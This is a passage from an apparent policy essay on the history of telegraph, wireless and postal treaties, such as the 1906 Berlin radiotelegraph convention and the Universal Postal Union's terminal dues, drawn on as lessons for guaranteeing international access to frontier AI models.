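Both countries had begun looking for alternatives long before the war. The censorship of news from South Africa alarmed them, according to Tworek's *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019). German officials became convinced that Britain was using its cables to spy on Germany, damage its reputation and turn neutral countries against it.

They first responded by laying their own cables. Headrick calls this "a hopeless endeavor", because cables were too expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. His verdict fits Germany, which lost its network in 1914. France fought that war on Britain's side, so its cables did not face the same threat.

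The second answer was wireless, which Britain could not cut at sea. In 1906 the German company Telefunken began building a giant station near Berlin to reach North America and Germany's West African colonies, and the Colonial Office in Berlin invested heavily in a colonial network. But stations abroad still had to be defended on land, and in late August 1914 German staff blew up the new relay station at Kamina, in Togo, as British and French troops approached.

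Long-distance wireless was expensive because it used very long radio waves, which required enormous antennas and a great deal of power. The station that France built after the war at Sainte-Assise had sixteen towers, each almost as high as the Eiffel Tower, and used as much electricity as a small town. A pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable.

France built high-powered radio stations to bypass the British network. By 1923 it had 3,150 kilowatts of capacity, close behind the United States with 3,400 and far ahead of the whole British Empire with 700. Germany, despite its defeat in the war, had 600. Headrick concludes that Britain's predominance in world telecommunications had vanished. Bypassing the British network had taken France more than twenty years from the censorship at Aden and required the resources of a great power.

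Smaller and poorer places got their alternative from shortwave radio. In 1924 Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian pioneer of commercial radio, showed that short waves could reach Australia from England. A shortwave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station of the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. Shortwave telegrams from England to Australia cost four pence a word, a twelfth of the cable price. On the route between France and Indochina, shortwave took 70 per cent of the traffic within a year.

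Cheap radio solved the problem of access but made eavesdropping easier. Britain kept paying an estimated $2.5 million a year to preserve cables that shortwave had made uneconomic, because its government knew how easily others could listen to radio. During the Second World War, British cable messages stayed secret, while the Allies regularly read German and Japanese radio traffic.

The nearest AI equivalent of a shortwave set is an open-weight model. Shortwave was as fast as the newest cables, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so a country that switches to them gives up some quality in return for security of supply.

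### The same powers in the present treaty

The telegraph union became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), now a UN agency to which every UN member state belongs. Articles 33 to 35 of the ITU Constitution repeat the terms of 1865. In Article 33, states recognise the public's right to correspond through the international service, with the same service, charges and safeguards for all users in each category. In Article 34, they keep the right to stop private telegrams and cut off other private telecommunications, on grounds almost identical to those of 1865. In Article 35, they keep the right to suspend the international service, generally or for certain countries or kinds of message, if they immediately notify the other members through the ITU's secretary-general.

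Users have somewhat less protection than they did in 1865. A state that stops a telegram must now notify the office that sent it, rather than the sender, and need not do so if the notice might endanger state security. No notice requirement applies when a state cuts off other private communications, such as a phone call or an internet connection.

States have used the procedure mostly for minor matters. The ITU's *Service Restrictions* (2012), which lists the notified restrictions in force on 15 March 2012, mostly covers countries that had closed their telex service or no longer accepted collect calls. It also records that Pakistan, Sudan, Syria, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen had suspended telecommunications with Israel, and that Kuwait and Lebanon refused telegrams to and from it. A suspension clause can therefore allow a state to belong to the union, recognise the public's right to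 correspond, and still exclude another member indefinitely.

The list includes no internet shutdowns. This is only weak evidence that governments failed to report them, because the ITU listed only restrictions still in force. A shutdown that had ended, such as Egypt's in early 2011, would not appear.

### Internet shutdowns and the duty to give notice

Governments now often shut down the internet. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, according to *Internet shutdowns*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Iran is the best-documented recent case. On 8 January 2026, during protests about the economy, the authorities imposed a nationwide blackout that cut connections to the global internet by about 98 per cent. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reported that traffic collapsed again on 28 February after American and Israeli strikes. *Post-war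 internet in Iran* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that by late June the government had reopened the internet under conditions, but speeds had fallen and Instagram and TikTok were extremely difficult to reach.

Hogan Lovells could not establish whether Iran had notified the ITU's members of the 2026 shutdowns. The Miaan Group, a rights organisation, wrote that Iran had neither given the notice Article 35 requires for earlier shutdowns nor explained them. Notice would in any case have done little for Iranians, because network monitors had already reported the shutdowns and Iran could still have kept the internet off for as long as it chose.

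Iran has invoked the treaty's powers more readily than its duties. In January 2026 its ambassador in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, wrote to the ITU's secretary-general that the government had taken "proportionate measures" once terrorist groups began using the internet. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) disputes this, citing regional disruptions in protest areas before the national blackout and interference with a basic protocol that video calls and streaming depend on. On 1 May Bahreini (2026) told the ITU's governing council that Articles 34, 35 and 45 recognise both the public's right to telecommunications and the sovereign right of states to regulate them. The public's right is in Article 33, which he did not cite, and Article 45 concerns harmful radio interference.

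Iran has also used the ITU's radio rules against a foreign supplier. Many Iranians got round the shutdowns with smuggled terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Under the radio rules a terminal needs permission from the country where it operates, so Iran asked the ITU's Radio Regulations Board to have the terminals disabled. The board has considered the matter since March 2023. Norway, which registered the satellite network with the ITU, refuses to order a general shutdown. In November 2025 the board noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals elsewhere, and strongly urged Norway to have the ones in Iran switched off. The board's summaries, in the ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, contradict ASL19's account that the board came round to Norway's view.

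At its next meeting, in March 2026, the board found that Norway was breaking the rules. It also extended its request to the United States, which argued that the board was exceeding its mandate. The board acknowledged that it had no authority to suspend the satellites' frequencies as a penalty, and it then only reported the dispute to the 2027 world radio conference. Despite its technical expertise and three years of evidence, the board could not make the two unwilling governments act. A user state that complained to a similar board about an AI cutoff could expect the same difficulty, and it would first need a rule that the home state had broken.

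In 2021 Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, asked the ITU to issue guidance that Articles 34 and 35 never authorise internet shutdowns. Hogan Lovells found no clear guidance in 2026. At the ITU's conference in Doha in November, governments agreed to strengthen networks, widen internet access and advance AI standards. The closing announcement did not resolve questions about the ITU's role in internet governance, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

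### What the union secured

The telegraph union did achieve its founders' main aims. Networks under different governments worked together, and in peacetime customers knew what a telegram would cost. Governments had good reason to keep those promises, since a telegram to Vienna was worthless to a French merchant unless the Austrian network delivered it.

AI lacks that mutual need. A hospital in Lyon needs Anthropic's data centres, but Anthropic's American customers get the same answers whether or not the hospital is connected. If the United States cut off France, it would lose revenue and goodwill, but its own service would continue. Britain was in much the same position towards the German colonies in 1900, and it gave its treaty partners the notice it owed them. Neither the union's founders nor its present members promised that messages would keep moving after a government on the route decided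 to stop them.

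## How a wireless treaty bound a dominant private company

The telegraph union's members promised to impose its rules on private companies only "as far as possible". Forty years later, the leading supplier of wireless telegraphy was a private company that refused messages from ships using its rivals' equipment. A treaty signed in Berlin in 1906 required governments to end this practice, and Britain, where the company was based, did so through the company's licence.

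### Marconi's closed network

Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in Britain in 1897. Its marine subsidiary leased wireless sets to shipowners, supplied the operators, and built a dozen coast stations at its own expense. Except in emergencies, the operators exchanged messages only with other Marconi stations. A shipowner who wanted to reach the coast stations therefore had to take both the set and the operator from Marconi, and each ship that joined made the network more valuable to other shipowners.

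The company gave several reasons. It claimed that rival systems infringed Marconi's patents, and two lawyers advised it that voluntarily exchanging messages with them would seriously weaken any lawsuit against them, according to a colonial file in the Public Record Office, Britain's national archive. It did not want competitors to profit from stations it had paid for. It also argued that only one company could keep discipline among operators sharing the same air, and that its equipment could not communicate reliably with other systems.

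Stephen Gwynn, the member of Parliament for Galway, defended the company by arguing that its monopoly rested on efficiency rather than legal privilege. Other firms were free to build their own stations, but a ship in mid-ocean could not choose which station was nearest.

### The *Deutschland* and the first Berlin conference

In March 1902 Prince Heinrich, brother of the German emperor, sailed home from the United States on the liner *Deutschland*, which carried German wireless equipment. Marconi stations refused to communicate with the ship. In the popular version, the prince tried to send a telegram himself, and the snub led the emperor to call an international conference. *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, Lykkebo's Danish study of the negotiations, treats this as an often-repeated story, not established fact. Germany also had a commercial motive. Its own wireless company, Telefunken, was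 formed in 1903 to resist Marconi, with the state's open support.

Nine countries met in Berlin that August. The German chairman said that rules should stop anyone from imposing one system on the others, and cited the Marconi company's practices as an example (Codding 1952, *International Telecommunication Union*). Under the draft before the delegates, governments would enforce the rules by granting concessions for coast stations only to operators who accepted them, according to the ITU's English record of the proceedings.

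Britain proposed letting coast stations charge extra for messages they were forced to handle from rival systems, but the 1903 Berlin conference voted this down. Seven delegations then agreed that coast stations must serve ships whatever wireless system they used (*Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*, reprinted by Howeth, 1963). Britain and Italy did not join them. Both governments had contracts with Marconi that forbade them to exchange messages with other systems.

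### From the treaty to the company's licence

Events including the Russo-Japanese War delayed the next conference until October 1906. Meanwhile, a 1904 act gave Britain the power to enforce a treaty it had not yet accepted, by putting the Post Office in control of wireless licences. The Post Office also ran the inland telegraph, whose lines the company needed to get messages from the coast to London.

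In August 1904 the company signed an agreement with the Post Office. If Britain joined a wireless convention, the company would exchange messages with other systems in the United Kingdom and on British ships, while keeping its patent rights. It would also release the Admiralty, the insurance market Lloyd's and its other customers from their contractual duty to refuse such messages. In return, for seven years it could add a surcharge to each message exchanged with another system, up to the coast station's ordinary share of the price. The Berlin conference had rejected such a surcharge.

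The treaty bound only states, so a German shipowner could not have sued the company under it. Britain owed the duty to the other governments, and the company owed it to Britain as a condition of doing business. The British government advised the colonies to put the same condition in their own licences. The FCC's licences for foreign carriers such as China Telecom work similarly.

The duty to exchange messages, which the company opposed for business reasons, also solved part of its patent problem. The government's law officers agreed that voluntarily exchanging messages with an infringing system could damage a later lawsuit. They thought an exchange required by the state as a condition of the licence would not harm the case, provided the company sued infringers without undue delay.

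### The Berlin convention of 1906

Twenty-seven countries signed the convention on 3 November 1906. Article 3, as translated in the Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909), obliged coast and ship stations to exchange messages "without regard to the particular system of radiotelegraphy adopted by these stations". Article 1 committed the governments to impose the convention on private operators of public coast stations and on all wireless stations aboard ships flying their flags, without the telegraph treaty's qualifier "as far as possible".

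Britain had persuaded the conference to leave the vote on Article 3 until the other articles were settled. The American delegates feared that amendments would weaken it in the meantime, according to *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906). They declared that they could not consider the convention without Article 3. When others objected that different systems could not work together, the Americans answered that the US Navy had been using eight systems for three years. The article passed unchanged.

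Britain got its exceptions in a separate protocol with the same legal force. A government could exempt any coast stations it chose, as long as other stations in the same region met the public's needs, and it alone decided how to meet that condition. Eighteen countries, including Germany and the United States, declared at once that they would not use this power. Italy signed on the understanding that it would ratify only when its contracts with Marconi expired, or earlier if it could renegotiate them.

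The Americans also wanted to require ships to exchange messages with each other. At first they stood alone, and the chief British delegate told them that his side would fight them "tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept this duty only for messages about saving life and property. The Americans refused and won by an almost unanimous vote, which nearly drove Britain out of the conference. The delegates kept Britain in by moving the ship-to-ship duty into an additional agreement, which Britain did not sign.

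### The fight over ratification

Sydney Buxton, the British postmaster general, told the colonial premiers in May 1907 that the delegates had "obtained every single point we wanted". He said all the existing British stations could be exempt, though Britain would have to provide others for international traffic. The transcript held by the Public Record Office (1907) records Alfred Deakin, the Australian prime minister, objecting that the Empire had "all to give and very little to gain" from opening its stations to countries that had few of their own.

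A committee of the House of Commons examined eighteen witnesses and narrowly recommended ratification in July. Sir Edward Sassoon, who sat on the committee, told the prime minister that a "very substantial minority" had dissented, according to Hansard. He later said that a Unionist, from the opposition, had cast the vote that saved the chairman's report.

Sassoon and Gwynn took the case to the full House on 30 July. Their best argument was that the convention allowed public stations only two wavelengths for ordinary traffic, 300 and 600 metres, so three ships calling at once would be bound to interfere with one another. Gwynn wanted stations to be free to use different wavelengths. He also warned that a duty to communicate with every system would hold the technology back to the level of the crudest, since the most advanced apparatus could not communicate with the rest.

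Richard Haldane, the war secretary, replied by citing the 1904 agreement. According to Hansard, he argued that the company had already given up any monopoly right by contract, so the government was taking nothing from it. The House rejected Sassoon's motion, and Britain ratified on 30 June 1908, the day before the convention took effect, while reserving the right to exempt stations. The United States, which had pressed hardest for the duty, had not ratified by March 1909. Hansard records that Buxton had told the Commons a year earlier that he did not see how American ratification affected Britain's decision.

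### The London convention of 1912

The next conference was already planned when the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and it opened in London on 4 June. The Marconigraph (1912), the company's own magazine, reported that discussion of wireless in disasters at sea had greatly increased public interest in the conference. Nobody now objected to compulsory exchange, and the company announced that it had ended its policy of refusal.

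Article 3 of the new treaty required every ship station to exchange messages with every other, whatever its system. The treaty also removed the power to exempt coast stations, according to the Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913). Other new rules required some ships to keep a constant wireless watch. The disaster had more to do with those rules than with the exchange of messages between systems, which the Berlin convention had settled in principle six years earlier.

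The United States had fought to make a private company accept messages, but it would not promise anything about what private companies charged for them. It declared that it had to abstain from any action on tariffs, because private companies carried some or all of its telegrams.

### Why the duty took hold

Marconi's position was strong, but other countries had alternatives. Germany could equip its ships with Telefunken sets, and American firms such as De Forest sold their own. When Deakin suggested that the conference would have collapsed if Britain had walked out, Buxton answered that the convention "would have gone through anyhow". Article 14 let members set their own conditions for messages to and from stations in non-member countries, so if Britain had stayed out, British ships could have faced in foreign ports some of the treatment that the *Deutschland* had received.

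British shipping also needed the other countries' stations. Some British merchant ships did not use Marconi equipment and could not count on Marconi's stations at home or abroad. The Admiralty had its own reasons to support ratification, since the convention kept public traffic off a band of wavelengths that the navy wanted, reduced interference and exempted naval stations from the duty to exchange messages.

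Historians disagree about what Britain had been defending. Headrick and others think it supported Marconi's bid for monopoly to secure communications under national control. Elisabeth Bruton, whose work Lykkebo discusses, argues that the government cared about the navy's secrecy and not about the company. Lykkebo found archival evidence that Britain lobbied smaller European states before the 1906 conference, which a Danish official described as an attempt to win the company a favour, though not a world monopoly. That lobbying is hard to reconcile with Bruton's reading, but a government wholly committed to the company is unlikely to have written the duty to exchange messages into its 1904 agreement. The most likely explanation is that Britain wanted to help Marconi as long as doing so did not harm the navy or the merchant fleet.

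The company still had the largest network after it lost the power to refuse other firms' customers. In August 1912 it advertised in The Marconigraph that more than 1,300 merchant ships carried its apparatus.

### What the duty did not cover

The Berlin convention required Marconi stations to accept telegrams from ships with German equipment, but it did not entitle shipowners to buy or lease Marconi sets. A similar rule for AI might require Anthropic's products to exchange data with software built on other companies' models, but it would not require Anthropic to sell Claude to a hospital in Lyon. The duty to serve in American carrier law goes further, because it requires a carrier to provide its own service to customers who ask for it.

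The convention also excused systems that could not communicate with others because of the nature of their technology, but not those fitted with a device to block rivals. This exception addressed Gwynn's worry about progress, and the 1912 treaty kept it. It also allowed an inventor of superior but incompatible equipment to lawfully keep the system closed. An AI developer could similarly claim that almost any feature of its model was inherent in the technology, and an outsider would have trouble disproving it.

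Both conventions applied to radio the articles of the 1875 telegraph treaty that let a state stop private messages or suspend the service, the power Britain had used during the South African War. So although Marconi could not turn away German ships for commercial reasons, the British government could still order it to do so.

Disputes between governments went to arbitration only if both sides agreed, and any member could leave on a year's notice. Sassoon doubted that the right to leave was much use, because Britain could hardly restore the old network once other systems had connected to it. If he was right, the difficulty of undoing the arrangement protected foreign ships better than the treaty's terms did.

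The remedy was also slow. The duty for coast stations took effect more than six years after the *Deutschland*'s voyage, and the London convention's general duty between ships took effect more than eleven years after it. Shipowners could wait because a wireless set stayed useful for years and a rival's stations might be within range. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, so a treaty that started with a conference after the cutoff would not have helped its users.

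## The postal union's single territory and shared rates

In 1874, the United States and twenty other countries signed a treaty at Berne that set an international price for a letter and let each member's mail cross the territory of all the others. The United States made these commitments about letters, which its own government carried, but at the London wireless conference of 1912 it would not make any promises about what private companies charged for messages.

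The organisation they founded is now the Universal Postal Union (UPU), a UN agency with 192 member countries. For nearly a century its members delivered each other's letters without charging one another. When they started charging, they set the fees by vote rather than by cost, and in 2018 the United States threatened to leave.

### What the members promised in 1874

Under Article 1 of the *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union*, the members formed "a single postal territory" for exchanging correspondence. Someone in Cairo could write to Copenhagen and pay once, in Egyptian stamps. Article 9 prohibited charging the sender or addressee anything the treaty did not provide for. The treaty covered letters, postcards, printed matter, business papers and merchandise samples of up to 250 grams, but not ordinary parcels.

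Article 10 guaranteed freedom of transit, the right to send mail through any other member's territory. A post office could send sealed bags or loose letters, and the country in between had to forward them by its fastest route. That country received 2 francs per kilogram of letters, or 4 francs if it carried them more than 750 kilometres. The Indian mail and the American railways between New York and San Francisco were exceptions and stayed under separate agreements.

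The standard price was 25 centimes for a letter of up to 15 grams. Each country could temporarily choose a rate between 20 and 32 centimes, and could add up to half the standard rate for a long sea voyage. A letter from Brussels therefore cost the same to St Petersburg as to Paris. Each country kept all the postage it collected, so members did not have to divide the price of each letter, as telegraph union members did with each telegram.

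Senders also had a better remedy than telegraph customers. If a registered item disappeared, the postal service that lost it generally owed 50 francs, unless its country's law exempted it from such payments for domestic mail.

The treaty had no equivalent of the telegraph union's suspension clause. A government could refuse printed matter, samples and business papers that broke its laws on publication, but it had no general power to stop letters. It could, however, leave the union on a year's notice after the first three years.

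### Why the bargain needed no strong enforcer

Suppose Belgium and Switzerland each send the other a million letters a year at 25 centimes. Each post collects 250,000 francs from its own customers and delivers a million foreign letters without charging the other post. If they billed each other for every delivery, both would end up in much the same financial position but with much more paperwork.

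Each post also had a reason to deliver the other's letters. Belgian customers paid for letters to Switzerland because they expected them to arrive, and if the Swiss post neglected Belgian mail, the Belgian post might neglect Swiss mail in return. Only transit payments needed accounts, and for those the posts weighed the mail for two weeks and used the result until someone asked for a new count. A small office in Berne circulated information and gave opinions on disputes. If members still disagreed about what the treaty meant, each chose an uninvolved member as arbitrator. None of these arrangements allowed the union to punish a country.

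The arrangement attracted new members quickly, including Japan in 1877. The 1878 convention, reprinted in *Multilateral Agreements, 1776-1917*, kept the single territory and changed the union's name to the Universal Postal Union.

Its weakness appears when traffic becomes unequal. If Belgium sends three million letters and Switzerland still sends one million, Belgium collects 750,000 francs and Switzerland 250,000, although Switzerland now delivers three times as many foreign letters. If each delivery costs 10 centimes, Switzerland spends 300,000 francs delivering Belgian mail, which is 50,000 more than its postage revenue, even before it pays to collect and dispatch its own letters.

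AI traffic is almost entirely one-sided, so countries could not cover the cost of access to frontier models by agreeing to serve each other free of charge.

### Terminal dues

Until 1969, the postal service that received a foreign item bore the whole cost of delivering it. Since then, the sender's postal service has paid the receiving one a fee, called terminal dues, for sorting and delivering letters and small packages of up to 2 kilograms. According to *Terminal Dues in the Age of Ecommerce* (2015), a study by the US Postal Service's Office of Inspector General, the union's members negotiated the rates every four years, with one vote per country, and the new rates took effect about eighteen months later.

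The fee gave receiving posts some compensation and subsidised poorer countries' participation in a worldwide network, but members did not intend it to match the cost of delivery. In 1999 the union adopted cost-based rates as a long-term goal and divided countries into two tiers for the transition. Posts in lower-income countries generally paid less.

The tiers did not keep up with economic growth. In 2015 the lower tier still contained 140 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil. Online shopping had also brought large amounts of merchandise into the letter post. The 1874 treaty had capped samples at 250 grams, but a Chinese shop could now send an American customer a package of up to 2 kilograms at rates designed mainly for letters.

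In an interview with Practical Ecommerce, Paul Steidler, a critic of the system, cited an American company that paid $6.20 to post a coffee mug to another town. Under UPU guidelines, 70 per cent of the domestic price is a rough measure of what sorting and delivery cost, which in this case is $4.34. At that rate the Postal Service would receive $1.86 less for delivering a foreign mug than for handling an American one, which would be reasonable because the foreign post has already collected the mug and paid to fly it over.

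Actual rates were often lower than the guideline. If a foreign post paid only half of the $4.34, its customer could spend up to $4.03 on everything else and still send the mug for less than the American company paid. Mark Meadows, who chaired a 2015 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Government Operations, said it was often cheaper to ship a small package from China than within the United States.

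Postal services in industrialised countries undercharged by about $2.1 billion in 2014, according to an estimate cited by the Inspector General that uses the same 70 per cent measure. The US Postal Service lost $75 million on inbound letters and small packages that year but made $119 million on outbound mail, partly because other countries also delivered American mail cheaply. Its combined surplus on the two was $710 million over five years, though the annual surplus fell from $274 million to $44 million, partly because the Postal Service moved some outbound parcels into another category.

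American retailers and private delivery firms had a stronger complaint than the Postal Service. The retailers competed with sellers whose postage was artificially low, and the private firms could not use terminal dues. Even so, the Inspector General found that the advantage was largest for light, cheap goods and shrank for heavier ones. At least eighteen operators carried small packages from China to the United States, and some competed with China Post by flying packages over in bulk and mailing them inside the country.

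The Postal Service had also tried a separate price. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Inbound China ePacket Costing Methodology* (2014) describes its fiscal 2011 agreement with China Post on the ePacket, a small package with tracking. The service lost at least $39 million in 2011 and 2012, according to *Postal Regulatory Commission Report Confirms Market Distortions in International Mail System*, published by the Lexington Institute, a think tank. The Institute describes such deals as cheaper than terminal dues, but the Inspector General wrote in 2015 that the ePacket rate was higher. The Inspector General is the better authority because it had access to the Postal Service's own prices. If it is right, the Postal Service lost money even at a rate above the union's.

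### The American threat to leave

Donald Trump took up the complaint in a presidential memorandum of 23 August 2018, *Modernizing the Monetary Reimbursement Model for the Delivery of Goods*. He demanded rates that would reimburse the Postal Service as fully as domestic postage did and would not favour foreign senders over American ones or postal operators over private carriers. He also wanted electronic customs data for packages, partly to catch shipments of opioids. He said the United States intended to keep participating fully in the union, but would consider "any appropriate actions" if a special congress in Ethiopia that September failed to agree on reforms.

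The congress did not satisfy him. On 17 October, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2018) announced that the United States would adopt self-declared rates, meaning terminal dues that the receiving country sets for itself, by January 2020 at the latest. The State Department gave notice of withdrawal the same day. As in 1874, the union's rules required a year's notice.

The members met again in Geneva in September 2019, three weeks before the deadline, and settled on a compromise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year, a threshold that suited the United States, could declare their own rates from July 2020. Other countries could phase theirs in from 2021. The members kept a ceiling on the rates, tied to domestic postage. The United States then withdrew its notice.

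The union had pursued cost-based rates for nearly twenty years, and it conceded the principle less than a year after the United States, a large member, threatened to leave. The threat was credible because the United States could set its own rates outside the union, and foreign posts would still have wanted to reach American addresses. Britain's position in 1906 had been weaker, since the wireless convention could have gone ahead without it. Other rich countries also stood to gain from higher terminal dues, which probably made the American demand easier to accept. The United States also had a reason to settle, because its post earned more on outbound mail than it lost on inbound.

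An AI treaty that fixed prices below the cost of computing would give the home state a similar grievance. The home state would also have more leverage, because a country that loses a postal agreement still has its own postal service, but a country that loses access to Claude may have no equivalent model. The one-year notice is the feature most worth copying, because it gave the other members time to negotiate while the mail kept moving.

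### Rates and volumes after Geneva

Terminal dues rose, and much of the traffic moved partly or wholly outside the UPU's system. Supply Chain Dive, citing a later study by the Inspector General, reported that US inbound international volume fell by 74 per cent over five fiscal years and outbound volume by 38 per cent. According to the summary in Postal Times' *The International Package Market*, much of the lost inbound mail had become domestic mail, because firms shipped goods to the United States in bulk by commercial carriers and posted them there for delivery to American homes.

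Higher rates were one of several causes. The UPU's *How diversification and multilateralism can drive postal growth* reports that new demands for customs data and sales tax made the postal route less convenient, and that online retailers built their own delivery networks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Cross-border mail worldwide fell by nearly 67 per cent between 2019 and 2025, according to Inkish News' *Universal Postal Congress sets future roadmap in Dubai this September*. The UPU's *Trends and drivers of international postal exchanges* also attributes the changes to a combination of the pandemic, customs rules and new rates.

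The old price rule therefore led the United States, which delivered at a loss, to threaten to leave the union, and led private firms to find ways round a price that only posts could use. Raising the rates kept the United States in the union but did not bring the packages back to the posts. For AI, a price rule that reflected computing costs would remove one reason for the home state to withdraw. Poorer countries would still need a subsidy to afford the service, and somebody would have to pay for it openly.

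### Political exclusions

The 1874 treaty had no procedure for expelling a member. In 1979 the union's congress still voted to expel South Africa because of apartheid, and the country returned only in 1994, after its first election open to all races. Mail kept moving under arrangements with individual countries, so expulsion affected South Africa's place in the union more than its people's mail.

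Russia's case is nearly the reverse. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's post stopped exchanging mail with it, and several other European posts, including Finland's and Britain's, suspended services to Russia. Sanctions and closed airspace also removed many of the usual routes. Russia remained a UPU member throughout, but its membership did not keep these services running.

### The collapse of mail to the United States in 2025

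The largest recent failure began with a change to a US customs rule, the de minimis exemption, which had let in goods worth up to $800 without duty. An executive order of 30 July 2025 reduced the limit to zero, according to a presentation in the UPU's *De minimis trends and their implications for the postal network* (2025). The change took effect on 29 August. The exemption had already ended in May for China and Hong Kong, and postal shipments from there had also stopped, according to FreightWaves' *De minimis light?*.

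The order required, for the first time, that carriers or firms approved by US customs collect the duty on packages posted to the United States and pass it on. It did not ban such packages, but airlines were unwilling or unable to collect the duty, and posts had no connection to the approved firms. The UPU's director general, Masahiko Metoki, conveyed members' concerns to the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in a letter of 25 August (UPU 2025), four days before the rule took effect.

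Postal traffic to the United States was 81 per cent lower on 29 August than on the previous Friday, according to figures the UPU (2025) compiled from postal operators' electronic messages. Eighty-eight operators told the union they had suspended some or all services to the country. The one-week comparison may overstate the fall if customers had hurried to post packages the week before, but on 3 October traffic was still 70.7 per cent below that earlier level, the UPU reported. Only a handful of operators had resumed service by then. FreightWaves named Germany's and Australia's among them.

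Metoki said that the union had a responsibility to guarantee the free circulation of mail "over a single postal territory". The union could not suspend the American rule, so it developed software to calculate the duty when a customer mailed a package. The first version, released on 5 September, worked only for postal operators with suitable counter systems. In October the union released a fuller version on a customs platform that 176 operators already used.

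Anthropic had similarly switched off Fable 5 for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Postal services had thirty days to prepare, but most could not comply in time. An AI treaty that prohibited only bans would leave a home state free to impose conditions that suppliers could not meet. To prevent that, the treaty would have to require the home state to keep the old rules in force until suppliers had a workable way to comply.

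The European Union caused a smaller disruption by introducing a three-euro duty on low-value goods from outside the bloc on 1 July 2026. Canada Post stopped accepting mail and parcels for a dozen EU countries, including France and Germany, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada Post pausing parcels to some EU countries over new customs rules* (2026). Jamaica's post suspended all outbound mail to the EU, so the duty on goods stopped letters as well as packages, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaica Post suspends outbound mail to European Union countries* (2026).

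In its October 2026 report, the union described the American and European changes as shocks that immediately affected international mail (Post & Parcel, *UPU*, 2026). Volume on a typical route fell by 9.8 per cent in the year to July, while total recorded shipments rose by 21.1 per cent (Arete News, *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes*, 2026). The total rose because growth on a few busy routes outweighed losses on many others. Total use of a frontier model could likewise keep rising while customers in dozens of smaller countries lost access, so anyone monitoring an AI guarantee would need figures for each country.

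## What equal pricing forbids and what it allows

In the 2018 postal dispute, the United States and the poorer countries that paid lower terminal dues could each call their preferred rates non-discriminatory, because the term covers at least four different rules.

### Four rules that share a name

The simplest rule is the same price for every customer. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a supplier country to give every treaty partner terms as good as those it gives any other country. National treatment requires it to give foreigners terms at least as good as those it gives its own nationals. Cost-based pricing ties each customer's price to the cost of serving that customer.

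Suppose a company sells a service in its home country and in two foreign countries, A and B. One unit costs $8 to supply at home and in A, and $12 in B, where electricity is more expensive. Each of the four price lists below breaks at least one of the rules.

| Price at home / in A / in B | Same price for all | Most-favoured-nation | National treatment | Cost-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 / $20 / $20 | Met | Met | Met | Breached |
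| $8 / $12 / $12 | Breached | Met | Breached | Breached |
| $12 / $8 / $12 | Breached | Breached | Met | Breached |
| $8 / $8 / $12 | Breached | Breached | Breached | Met |

On the last list, the company would argue that its service in B is a different service because it costs more to supply. A treaty would have to specify whether higher costs justify higher prices, as they did for American telegraph companies.

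None of the four rules requires anyone to sell. *Mexico*, Neven and Mavroidis's commentary on a trade dispute over telephone charges, calls a promise of most-favoured-nation treatment an "empty shell" if the state has made no commitment to open its market, because the state can keep the promise by refusing everyone. The US order of June 2026 treated all foreign countries alike, so it would have passed a most-favoured-nation test. After Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for Americans too, the result would also have passed a national-treatment test.

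### The Panama Canal tolls

In 1850 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would have exclusive control of a canal across Central America. By 1901 the United States wanted to build one alone, and Britain gave up its rights under the old treaty in return for a promise of equal treatment. In the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America* (1902), the United States agreed to open the canal to the ships of all nations "on terms of entire equality", with charges that were "just and equitable".

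In August 1912, before the canal opened, Congress exempted American ships from tolls when they carried goods between American ports, such as New York and San Francisco. President William Howard Taft defended the exemption in a memorandum that the Cambridge lawyer Oppenheim examined in detail in *The Panama Canal Conflict between Great Britain and the United States* (1913). Taft argued that the United States had built the canal with its own money on territory that Panama had ceded to it. He read "all nations" in the treaty as all foreign nations, which meant that the treaty promised them most-favoured-nation treatment but left the United States free to favour its own ships.

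Oppenheim answered that the United States had no canal to grant in 1901. It could build one alone only because it had accepted the equality rule, and it acquired the canal territory two years later subject to that rule. He added that the same article prohibited acts of war in the canal. If its rules bound only foreigners, as Taft read them, the United States could fight there and the canal would no longer be neutral.

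The United States also argued, more narrowly, that the exemption took no business from foreign ships because they could not legally carry coastwise cargo, according to the diplomatic correspondence held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain had indicated in its first note, in July 1912, that it might not object to an exemption that helped only the coastwise trade, but it thought that no regulation could confine the benefit in that way. Oppenheim pointed out that a ship in the American coastwise trade could also trade with Mexican and South American ports, where it would compete with British ships.

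In its reply of January 1913, the United States said that its exemption for certain American ships did not raise the toll for foreign ships, because the officials who set the rate had counted the exempt ships' tonnage as if those ships were paying.

The two governments also argued about refunds. Taft pointed out that any foreign government could pay back its shipowners' tolls, and asked why the United States should be the only country unable to help its own ships. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, replied in November 1912 that the treaty left every country free to subsidise its shipping, as his note in the National Library of New Zealand records. He still held that exempting a class of ships from the toll broke the treaty. A shipowner might end up with the same amount of money either way, but a subsidy leaves the toll equal and shows up as a government expense, so other countries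 can see who is paying for it.

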